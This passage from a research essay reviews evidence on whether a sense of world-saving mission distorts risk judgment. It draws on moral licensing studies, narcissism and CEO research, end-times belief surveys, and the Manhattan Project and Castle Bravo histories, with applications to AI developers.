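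In the published version, with more than 1,500 workers, the number who shirked rose by 24 percent when the firm advertised its good works. This increase is relative, so if 25 of 100 workers would have shirked anyway, 31 would shirk after reading about the donations. The 2017 draft reports the most cheating when the firm gave on the workers' behalf, as licensing would predict, though the difference from the other message was not quite statistically significant.

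Burbano and Chiles (2018) reached the opposite conclusion in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*. They hired workers on the same marketplace to make market research calls and report the results. Workers had reason to think nobody could check their reports, but the researchers secretly owned the phone numbers and could see which calls had taken place. Of the five calls, workers who had read about the employer's good works falsely reported 0.65 fewer than workers who hadn't. Requiring workers to sign an honor code had about the same effect. Neither measure stopped workers from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned.

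Burbano and Chiles criticize List and Momeni's draft because its main results were significant only when the wording gave workers the credit, and they say real firms seldom write that way. The objection is fair for a company that donates to schools, but weaker for one that tells its researchers they are personally protecting humanity, because that gives them far more credit than a line about a donation does.

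The results in Burbano and Chiles are mixed. In a survey of about 200 full-time employees, those who felt they were personally doing good said they would be less likely to lie to their employer. But in the experiment with real calls, workers who said they volunteered for charities misbehaved more. The experiment didn't assign people to volunteer, so volunteers may have differed from the rest in ways unrelated to licensing. Scandals in charities likewise can't show that the good work caused the misconduct.

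### Work that feels meaningful

Ong and colleagues suggest that whether an organization's good deeds lead employees to help others more or less depends on what the job means to them. Across two field studies and an experiment, employees who saw their work as a calling, or as important to others, helped more if their organization was socially responsible. Employees who found little meaning in their work helped less. Ong and colleagues think that meaning makes people want to benefit others, while people without it are more likely to feel that the organization has already done their share.

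Someone who believes that her work will save billions of people must find it extremely meaningful. By this account, she should be more conscientious than other employees, and the usual worry about licensing would apply to colleagues who took the job for the salary. But these studies measured helping, such as volunteering or giving, and a very helpful person can still test her software badly. The pattern also depends on an interaction, meaning an effect that changes direction between groups. Interactions take much larger samples to establish, and Donnelly and colleagues recommend that researchers find a single reliable case of licensing before looking for interactions.

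*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of earlier work, proposes that people tend to stay consistent when they think about the values behind a good deed, and to give themselves license to behave badly when they think about what they have achieved. If so, a developer who thinks "I care about safety" would behave better than one who thinks "we finished a big safety project last month." The review predates most of the large replications, so this idea is better treated as a hypothesis than as advice for managers.

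### Almost no measurements of risk judgment

These experiments measured outcomes such as hiring, donating, cheating, shirking and buying luxuries. Almost none of the studies measured how likely or how serious participants thought a harm was, so even a large and reliable licensing effect wouldn't show that people who feel virtuous underestimate danger.

Two of the replications by Blanken and colleagues came close to testing whether moral licensing affects judgment of risk. Participants wrote about themselves using flattering, unflattering or neutral words, then imagined managing a factory. All the manufacturers in the industry had agreed to run filters against toxic gases 60 percent of the time, though running them was expensive. Participants said how often they would run theirs. They then rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much environmental damage would result from running the filters less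 than agreed, and how likely a manager would be to get caught doing so. Using flattering words did not change either rating in the study of 150 students or in the study of 940 people online.

The ratings had no correct answer, and participants earned nothing for accuracy. More importantly, the flattering words didn't make people run the filters less either. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who do license themselves also convince themselves that the damage will be small.

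Moral licensing could distort a developer's risk estimates only if it worked through moral credentials, which change how she interprets her own behavior, rather than moral credit, which offsets behavior she knows is wrong. She would also have to count her mission as a good deed already done, even though its benefits lie in the future. And the effect would have to occur when she is alone with the test results, the condition in which Rotella and colleagues found the least evidence for it.

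The size of the lapse probably matters too. According to the 2016 review, licensing should occur only if the later act doesn't openly threaten an identity the person cherishes. A developer who sees herself as humanity's protector would threaten that identity by releasing a system she knows could kill people, but might not by leaving a doubtful result out of a safety report. Likewise, a campaigner could repeat a frightening statistic without checking it and still feel honest. If licensing affects either of them, it is more likely to lead to small lapses like these than to one reckless decision.

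## Surveys of grandiosity, mission and belief in the end of the world

Surveys can measure beliefs that people may have held for years, such as a developer's expectation that she will save humanity, whereas an experimenter can make someone feel virtuous only briefly. But people aren't randomly assigned these beliefs, so something other than the mission may explain any difference in how they judge risk.

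### Thinking oneself exceptionally good

Grandiose narcissists have an inflated view of themselves and constantly look for confirmation of it. Most research on them concerns agentic narcissism, in which people think they are unusually clever, capable or powerful. In *Communal Narcissism* (2012), Gebauer, Sedikides and colleagues argued that other people meet the same needs by seeing themselves as exceptionally helpful, caring or able to save others. They called these people communal narcissists.

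The team first asked 342 people, most of them young American women, to write down any grandiose thoughts they sometimes had about themselves. About two-thirds of the clear answers were about ability or status ("I am the most intelligent person") and a third were about goodness ("I am the most helpful person"). People who had many thoughts of one kind did not tend to have more or fewer of the other.

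Gebauer and colleagues then turned the thoughts about goodness into a questionnaire of 16 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Half describe the present and half the future, such as "I will be able to solve world poverty."

That statement comes close to salvation framing, but the questionnaire could misclassify people who build AI. Nearly everyone who claims they could solve world poverty is overestimating themselves, but the head of a leading AI company might agree with the statement because her company's technology could have that effect. To tell whether her view of herself is inflated, researchers would have to compare it with something they can check.

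In *Agentic narcissism, communal narcissism, and prosociality*, Nehrlich, Gebauer and colleagues (2019) compared how helpful people said they were with what they did when given a chance to help (688 participants) and, in a second study, with how acquaintances rated them (336 participants). Communal narcissists rated themselves as more helpful than other participants rated themselves, but they didn't help more, and their acquaintances didn't rate them as more helpful. People who scored low on communal narcissism didn't exaggerate their helpfulness.

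Agentic narcissists were less helpful than others and described themselves that way. They exaggerated their helpfulness only modestly, about as much as people who weren't narcissistic. So the people who cared most about being good had the least accurate view of their own goodness.

In the earlier 2012 research, 106 German students rated one another, and those who saw themselves as especially warm and helpful got below-average ratings for warmth and helpfulness from the others. Nehrlich and colleagues, who used larger samples, found that communal narcissists were about as helpful as anyone else, which is probably the safer conclusion.

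These errors about oneself can carry over into estimates of risk. A developer who estimates the chance of a disaster has to guess how careful her own team will be. If she thinks the team will catch 95 percent of dangerous faults and it catches only 80 percent, four times as many will get through as she expects. None of these studies asked people for such an estimate.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

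The link between narcissism and overconfidence is clearest in a task that the psychologist Delroy Paulhus and his colleagues developed. Participants see a list of names and terms from academic subjects, some of them invented, and mark the ones they know. Suppose one person claims to know 50 percent of the real items and 10 percent of the invented ones, while another claims 70 and 30 percent. The gap is 40 points for both, so they are equally good at telling real items from invented ones, but the second person exaggerates more.

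Gebauer and colleagues recount that agentic narcissists claimed more knowledge than others across many subjects without being more accurate. Other studies found that they rated themselves as more intelligent than other people did, although their IQ scores were no higher. They were especially likely to credit their ability when they did well on an intelligence test and to blame bad luck when they did badly. A developer who explained results this way would learn little from a near miss.

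The exaggeration is selective. Agentic narcissists didn't overclaim knowledge of musicians, presumably because their self-image doesn't depend on it. When Gebauer and colleagues made a version of the task about humanitarian organizations, health charities and animal protection, the communal narcissists exaggerated instead. If people overclaim mainly in the areas they are proud of, somebody who prides herself on protecting humanity might be well calibrated about next year's revenue but overconfident about safety.

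### Chief executives who like the spotlight

Few chief executives will fill in a questionnaire about their own narcissism, so Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's all about me*, looked for public signs of it. They studied 111 heads of American computer companies between 1992 and 2004 and measured how prominent their photographs were in the annual report, how prominently they featured in press releases, how often they said "I" and similar words in interviews, and how much more they earned than the company's second-highest-paid executive.

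Companies whose chief executives scored high changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results were more extreme, both good and bad, and varied more from year to year. On average, though, they performed no better or worse than other companies.

The equal average performance suggests that narcissism makes these chief executives more willing to gamble, rather than more likely to overestimate their chances. If they had regularly overestimated their chances, their companies should have done worse, unless some other strength made up for the bad bets. Greater willingness to gamble can be harmless in business, because an investor who owns shares in twenty such companies can offset the losses with the gains, but nobody can spread the risk of extinction this way.

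Chatterjee and Hambrick came closer to studying judgment in a later paper, *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (2011), which looked at what makes chief executives bolder. They measured how much 152 heads of computer companies spent on acquisitions, research and equipment. In a second sample, of 131 heads of companies in various industries that made major acquisitions, they measured how far above the market price the companies paid.

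Chief executives generally took more risk after their companies did well and less after they did badly. The most narcissistic ones responded much less to those results but became especially bold after media praise or awards. Praise for past work is weak evidence that the next acquisition is worth the price, so their confidence may have risen for reasons unrelated to the risk. By analogy, a founder whom magazines celebrate as humanity's protector might take more risks because of the coverage and respond less to a bad test result. But the researchers measured spending, and a person can spend more without changing her estimate of the odds.

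For a similar reason, Chatterjee and Hambrick avoid the word "overconfidence." They argue that an observer can call someone's confidence excessive only by knowing the true odds of that particular decision. Most acquisitions lose money for shareholders, but a given one might be different, and it isn't fair to wait for the outcome and then decide whether the person was reckless or brave. The same objection applies to calling an AI company overconfident on the grounds that most technology projects fail.

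According to the Strategic Management Society's *Understanding How CEO Narcissism Can Shape Risk Taking*, narcissistic chief executives make board discussions of risky proposals more optimistic, and their boards then put more money into risky strategies. Over time, these executives fill the board with directors who favor them. Such a board would be a poor check on a founder's estimate of danger, even if every director were honest.

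### Whether a photograph reveals a personality

All this assumes that photographs, pronouns and pay measure narcissism, but each has other possible explanations. A designer may have chosen the photograph, and a founder may say "I" because she started the company alone. Pay is the most troublesome sign, because a chief executive who earns far more than her colleagues may have a weak board, which would also let her make large acquisitions. The link between high scores and bold strategy could then be due to power rather than personality.

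Honsová, Kubíček and Pauknerová combined 124 studies of narcissistic chief executives from 2007 to 2025 and found that the results depended strongly on the method:

| How researchers measured narcissism | Link with company performance |
|---|---|
| Chief executives' answers about themselves | weak, sometimes negative |
| Ratings by other people | small and positive |
| Public signs, such as photographs or the size of a signature | mixed or inconsistent |

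If all three methods measured the same trait, they should have given roughly the same answer. Honsová and her coauthors think the public signs may reflect something other than narcissism. In *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from the Prague University of Economics and Business, she says the field still lacks a measure that is both reliable and easy to use with top managers. Their result also tempers the more hopeful view in an earlier meta-analysis. *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism* (Kraft, 2022) argues that narcissistic chief executives may help their companies by making them more innovative.

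Another recent meta-analysis, *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026), combined 420 studies and found that companies with more narcissistic chief executives did more for society and also behaved more irresponsibly. But companies that did more good works tended to behave more irresponsibly whatever their chief executive was like, possibly because large companies have more money for good causes and more chances to do harm. The result for narcissistic chief executives therefore may not show that people who want to be seen saving the world cut corners on the way.

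These findings are also hard to apply to people who believe they are saving humanity, because the chief executive studies concern agentic narcissism, and Gebauer and colleagues found that agentic and communal narcissism are largely independent. A founder who wants fame and one who wants to be humanity's benefactor may look alike in an annual report and still judge risk differently.

### Charities that think well of themselves

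Charity workers are a better match for the sense of mission, since many of them can truthfully say their work saves lives. In *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein examine what happens when staff idealize their non-governmental organization (NGO). They developed a tool to measure this idealization and its link with unethical behavior. They distinguish three mechanisms, each associated with more unethical behavior.

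In moral justification, staff reason that a goal as good as their mission excuses questionable means. For example, an aid worker might bribe an official to get a food convoy through a checkpoint. He knows that bribery does harm and accepts the harm for the sake of the people in the camp. He may estimate the danger accurately and still accept too much harm.

Staff who feel morally superior because of their organization's values trust their own moral standards more than laws or ordinary social norms. A charity might ignore a data protection law because it is sure it would never misuse anyone's records. An AI company could treat an outside safety rule as meant for less conscientious competitors. People who think this way give up a precaution, and may never estimate how much it protected them.

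Of the three mechanisms, moral naivety is the one that distorts judgment of risk. Staff assume that anyone who chose such work must be good, so they neglect oversight. A charity that hires aid workers without checking their past, for example, has underestimated the chance that one of them will abuse the people in his care. The equivalent at an AI company would be to guard its most dangerous systems poorly against its own employees because it assumes they all care about humanity.

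These distinctions are useful even though the evidence for them is limited. The study covers only NGOs, so it can't show that charities behave worse than ordinary companies. The misconduct might also have come first, with employees idealizing the mission afterwards to excuse a rule they had already broken. Still, the findings don't depend on the disputed evidence for moral licensing, because an employee can be naive about colleagues without having done anything good first.

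### Who expects the world to end

In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39 percent of American adults said that humanity is living in the end times (Diamant, 2022). People can believe this without any sense of mission, but someone who expects the world to end and thinks she can influence how it ends comes close to salvation framing.

Billet, White and colleagues (2026) measured both beliefs in *End of world beliefs are common*. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they ran a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish or Muslim, or had no religion. About 29 percent agreed that the world would end within their lifetime.

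Participants answered 25 questions covering five dimensions of belief about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence they personally have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to answer questions about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. About 280 people answered questions about technological risks, which included AI and disinformation.

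For these risks, participants rated separately how severe the threat was and how much of its harm they would be willing to tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme measures against it: spending 10 percent of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order (Felton 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

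| Belief about the end of the world | How people who held it more strongly responded |
|---|---|
| It is near | saw threats as more severe, supported extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | saw threats as more severe, supported extreme action more |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | supported extreme action less |
| They can influence it | supported extreme action more, probably tolerated more risk |
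| It will be a good thing | tolerated more risk, supported extreme action more |

Personal control is the dimension closest to the belief that billions of lives depend on oneself. Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that people who felt such control were more willing to accept dramatic government and economic intervention. The link with risk tolerance is less certain. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that people who felt they had a stake in the outcome and also viewed the end with some acceptance tolerated more risk. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that people can tolerate distressing threats if they believe their actions matter and that a utopia will follow. Feeling in control may therefore raise risk tolerance only in people who also accept or welcome the end.

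Some survey participants understood "the end of the world" as extinction, but others meant a transformation of civilization that leads to something better. An AI developer who expects the technology to replace the present world with one free of disease and poverty could count as believing that the end is near, that it will be good and that she can influence it. A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone would agree that the end is near and that people can influence it, but not that it will be good. If the survey results applied to these two people, both would favor drastic measures, but the developer would be more tolerant of the danger.

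### Tolerating a risk and fighting it

People who welcomed the end of the world supported extreme action against global threats, which is odd. Someone who looks forward to the apocalypse has little reason to support martial law to prevent it, and someone who can live with a risk has little reason to support spending a tenth of the economy on it. According to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, the researchers were also puzzled. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or a general belief in conspiracies explained the result, and neither did.

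One possible explanation is that the extreme measures are themselves dangerous. Overthrowing the government might reduce some global risk, but it could also start a civil war. A person who tolerates a lot of danger could accept both the threat and the risky response, while a cautious person would dislike both. Tolerating risk and supporting extreme action would then both be signs of boldness. People who tend to agree with whatever statement they read would also produce the pattern. More research could separate risk tolerance from support for extreme action by including extreme measures that are expensive but safe.

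If boldness is the explanation, it would apply to AI too. Racing to build a powerful system before a careless rival does and sabotaging a data center to stop a company are both risky ways to prevent harm. A builder and a campaigner who both feel that the outcome depends on them might be more willing than other people to accept the risks of their own plans.

*Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a paper on religion and climate change, describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed. It cites research on mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal rather than just destruction. These students may have cared about the future as much as anyone else.

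The results on severity are easier to explain but less informative. A person who expects humans to bring about the end of the world within her lifetime must already think that some man-made threat is severe, so when she rates threats as severe, she is partly repeating that belief. Nobody knows the correct ratings, so the survey also can't show whether the people who expected the end overrated the threats or everyone else underrated them.

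The links are also modest. StudyFinds reports that end-of-the-world beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in perceived severity and 16 percent of the variation in risk tolerance. These are respectable figures for a survey of attitudes, but using participants' beliefs to guess their severity ratings would typically produce errors only about 8 percent smaller than guessing the average rating for everyone.

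### Grandiose people may choose grand missions

A survey could find that people who work to save the world are more often overconfident than people who don't, even if the work changed nobody. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people are grandiose. Grandiose people are overconfident 60 percent of the time, and everyone else 30 percent of the time. Half of the grandiose people take a job at a company that promises to save humanity, but only a tenth of the others do.

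The company then has 140 employees, 50 of whom are grandiose. About 41 percent of its staff are overconfident, compared with 32 percent of people who work elsewhere. The nine-point difference exists because the company attracted people who were already overconfident, though an outsider might blame its talk of saving humanity.

Researchers can try to remove such differences by comparing people who are similar in other ways. Billet and colleagues accounted for neuroticism and political conservatism, among other things, and the beliefs still predicted how people responded to risk. But this method removes only the differences that researchers think of and measure well. The studies of chief executives show how hard it is to measure their grandiosity.

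*The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* reports six studies in which people's general beliefs about the world were consistently linked to how threatening they found a pandemic. When the researchers tried to shift those general beliefs experimentally, people's view of the pandemic didn't change. The researchers can't tell whether the beliefs weren't causing the perceptions or the brief exercise was too weak to alter a view of the world that people had held for years. An experiment that had AI developers read one paragraph about billions of lives depending on them could also be too weak, so a null result would not show that the belief leaves their judgment of risk undistorted.

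Testing the same people repeatedly would help. An AI company could give recruits a questionnaire on their sense of mission and a calibration test in their first week, and repeat both two years later. If the recruits were overconfident from the start and stayed that way, the company had selected overconfident people. If their overconfidence grew along with their sense of mission, the mission would be a more plausible cause, though promotion or praise could still explain the change. Researchers would also have to keep testing people who left, because an employee who loses faith in the mission, or who decides, as Coxon did, that the company isn't acting responsibly, is likely to be gone before the second test.

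## The record of nuclear weapons programs

Weapons programs can show what people do when lives really depend on them, which questionnaires can't. Some of the people who ran these programs left letters and calculations written before they knew the outcome. The best documented program is the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. People at AI companies like to compare their own work to it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, advises readers to treat the project as an account of a similar situation, not as an exact guide to a new one.

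Writers usually choose historical cases because they ended badly, which makes it easy to find a pattern. Nearly every weapons program claims to protect a whole nation, so nearly every weapons accident has such a claim behind it, whether or not the claim had any effect. It helps to include cases that ended well and to ask the same questions about each one:

- Did the people in charge say that very many lives depended on them?
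- What did they know about the risk at the time?
- Did they discount it, treating it as smaller than their evidence suggested?
- What else could explain what they did, such as rivalry, deadlines or orders?

A case is evidence of distortion only if people who believed that billions of lives depended on them discounted a risk, and only if rivalry, deadlines and orders don't explain their behavior just as well.

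### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a few other physicists at Berkeley to discuss weapon designs. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to start fusion, in which light atoms combine. He then asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse, in which case a single test might burn the whole atmosphere.

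In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei, which repel each other, could get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely," and he recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

Accounts differ on the date of the trip to see Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates it to July 1943, but Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) dates it to the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's story better. They also differ on how well the physicists had settled the question of ignition. Bethe said he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute." Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei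 fuse, so the physicists couldn't strictly call ignition impossible before the first atomic test, Trinity, on July 16, 1945.

Konopinski did more detailed calculations at Los Alamos, and in August 1946 he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. They reasoned that a fusion fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. The physicists compared the two rates:

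safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

If the factor stays above 1, the fire goes out. Since they had no measurements, the three men decided to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as often as their size allows and that each reaction releases the largest plausible amount of energy.

The safety factor still never fell below about 1.6, a low it reached only at around 100 billion degrees, according to the summary quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that bombs heat the atmosphere to a few million degrees, where nitrogen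 hardly fuses. Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed.

Choosing the most dangerous assumption at each step is a good defense against wishful thinking, because it stops someone who wants a reassuring answer from resolving every unknown in favor of that answer. But it doesn't protect against a process nobody has thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged this limit when they wrote that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable.

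Ord credits the physicists with investigating the danger when other teams might have dismissed it. But he notes that secrecy kept outsiders from checking the calculations, and scientists who wanted their country to have the bomb were vulnerable to motivated thinking. He suggests that a second team should have worked on the problem separately, and a "red team" should have made the strongest case for stopping. He also doubts that a handful of scientists had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was good enough.

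### Three in a million

Retellings of this story often include a number from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the interview. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation showed it to be "slightly less."

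In Buck's version, Compton set a limit of three in a million, and the calculated risk fell just below it. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited Buck's figure in an article warning that a nuclear explosion could still destroy the planet. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability. Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of Compton's remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. The figure may never have guided anyone's decision.

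If Compton did set such a limit, it was stricter than it sounds. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people in six years, or more than 30,000 a day. A bomb that shortened the war by several hours would therefore have justified the risk, if we count only people then alive. Yet Buck also quotes Compton as saying that accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than risking the end of mankind. People in Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment showed a similar inconsistency when they called a harm unacceptable at any level and then often approved a small chance of it.

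A tiny calculated risk also has a more general problem, which is that the calculation may be wrong:

total risk = (chance it is right × risk if right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if wrong)

Suppose a team calculates that a risk is three in a million, with a 99 percent chance of being correct. If the team has made a mistake, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 13 in a million, and 10 of the 13 come from the possible mistake. A person who reports only the calculated figure is overconfident, even if she did the arithmetic honestly.

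The physicists' own statements about ignition varied over the years:

| When | Who | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after the war | Bethe, to a Senate committee | "extremely unlikely" |
| October 1945 | Teller, about a hydrogen bomb | "not the remotest possibility" |
| August 1946 | Konopinski, Marvin and Teller | "unreasonable to expect," but more work desirable |
| 1976 | Bethe | "simply impossible" |
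| 1991 | Bethe | "absolute nonsense" |

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" before examining it. Better measurements and many tests that had left the atmosphere intact supported his later certainty. But people tend to remember having been surer than they were, so what he said in 1991 is weak evidence of how sure he was in 1942.

Teller's statement of October 1945, made in a letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the most suspicious because he badly wanted the United States to build a hydrogen bomb. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity. Less than ten months later, he put his name to a report that asked for more research. Like the debaters who came to believe their assigned side, he was most confident when he was arguing for something. Still, a single letter can't establish this, and Teller himself had first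 raised the danger, while working on the same weapon.

Some of the physicists joked about the end of the world. Before Trinity, Fermi took bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, which Bethe thought was meant to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had heard the jokes, but when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe was wondering whether a part he had helped design would work. Adolf Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. So joking about a danger doesn't show that a person has a noble mission or thinks the danger is unreal.

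Compton and Oppenheimer believed they were racing Hitler to a weapon that could decide the war, but they didn't ignore Teller's warning that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The rivalry gave them another reason to continue, because if Teller had been right, a German test could also have burned the atmosphere, and stopping the American project would not have removed the risk. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which one actor going ahead is enough to cause the harm. Although they felt responsible for the outcome of a world war, they investigated the danger and got the answer right, but they didn't ask anyone else's permission to run the test.

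### The physicist who left

The Manhattan Project also tested whether people who were building a bomb because they feared a German one would stop once that reason had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him explaining that he started work on the bomb because he had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using such a weapon. He didn't expect anyone to drop the Allied bomb, even on Germany.

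The Allies' fear of a German bomb was reasonable given the evidence they had, though they overestimated how close Germany was to building one. Ord notes that German physicists understood by July 1940 that plutonium could be used in a bomb. In April 1942, they showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it was given, three months before the Americans did. Germany also spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a serious attempt.

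In late 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

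*Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, gives the reasons Rotblat heard from colleagues who stayed on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

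Only the argument about Japan replaced one claim about saving lives with another. The war in the Pacific was killing large numbers of people, so the new claim wasn't necessarily a rationalization. But it is suspicious when a new justification appears just as the old one fails. One test is whether the new reason would have been enough to start the work. A scientist who would have joined in 1943 to defeat Japan had a good reason to stay, but one who had joined only to deter Hitler, and would have refused to build a bomb for use against Japan, had to explain what had changed besides the years already spent on the project.

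Curiosity or career worries could keep a physicist at Los Alamos even if he judged the dangers of the bomb accurately. The project's size and strict timetable also gave it momentum. At its peak it employed about one in every thousand Americans, according to Ord. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, had never needed the German threat as a reason to continue. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

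Rotblat stayed for months after he began to doubt. In a later account quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he could see from the beginning that his presence wasn't really justified, but he couldn't be sure that Germany wouldn't find a shortcut. If a German bomb could have killed ten million people, even a 1 percent chance that Germany would build one meant 100,000 expected deaths. Evidence that lowered the chance from 30 percent to 1 percent should have greatly changed people's estimates, but it might not have changed what they did. The belief that so many lives are at stake can therefore keep a project going without distorting anyone's judgment of risk.

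Rotblat's list of his colleagues' reasons is limited evidence. He was the one who had left, he published the list forty years later, and he could not discuss his decision with his colleagues at the time. In his telling, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file accusing him of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat easily disproved the accusations, but the chief still insisted that he keep his reasons for leaving to himself. The New York Review of Books reports that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. He agreed to cite family reasons, so the others never heard his argument that the work had lost its purpose.

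A project could reduce this problem by having its members write down at the start which discovery would make them stop. If they later continued despite that discovery, they would have to defend their new reason openly. Rotblat wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### Castle Bravo

Nuclear testing after the war produced a clear case of misjudged danger. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) writes in *Castle Bravo at 60* that the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Ord gives the prediction as 5 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6.

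The mistake concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which neutrons split to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would do nothing, but fast neutrons split it too, making more tritium and releasing another neutron each time. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

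The designers were also too sure of their prediction. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives their estimated range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the actual yield was almost double the upper limit. A well-calibrated team would rarely be surprised by this much. The range also left out a possibility that the team had assumed would not occur.

Ord takes the error as a warning about the earlier calculation on igniting the atmosphere, because the designers of Bravo had more time and knew more about fusion. The comparison is partly fair. An error by a factor of 2.5 would have been enough to overturn a safety factor of 1.6, though that factor applied only at temperatures no bomb could reach. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst about nitrogen, while the designers of Bravo assumed that lithium-7 would add nothing to the yield. That assumption was safe for estimating the minimum yield, but it risked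 understating the maximum, which mattered for the safety of people downwind.

The error in the predicted yield is hard to blame on wishful thinking, because a gap in nuclear physics explains it without reference to the designers' motives. Those motives also could have pushed the prediction in either direction. The error made the test look safer, as a designer who wanted permission to test might have been tempted to do, but one who wanted to impress the military would have been tempted to predict a larger explosion.

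### The fallout

The Castle Bravo explosion carried radioactive coral high into the air, and the debris fell on inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, estimates that about 665 island residents were overexposed and describes Bravo as the only American nuclear test to do immediate harm to civilians. The military evacuated Rongelap, Utirik and Rongerik atolls. Many islanders later suffered serious health problems.

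The fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, who came home ill. One of them later died, and Wellerstein notes that people still dispute whether the radiation or the medical treatment killed him.

Wellerstein attributes the exposure to the unexpectedly high yield and a change in the wind, which was supposed to carry the fallout over open ocean. But at a briefing around midnight, forecasters had told the commanders that the winds had become less favorable and that some were blowing toward Rongelap. The commanders went ahead in the morning. Less fallout would have reached the islands if the bomb had produced the predicted 6 megatons, so the low estimate may have made a doubtful forecast look acceptable.

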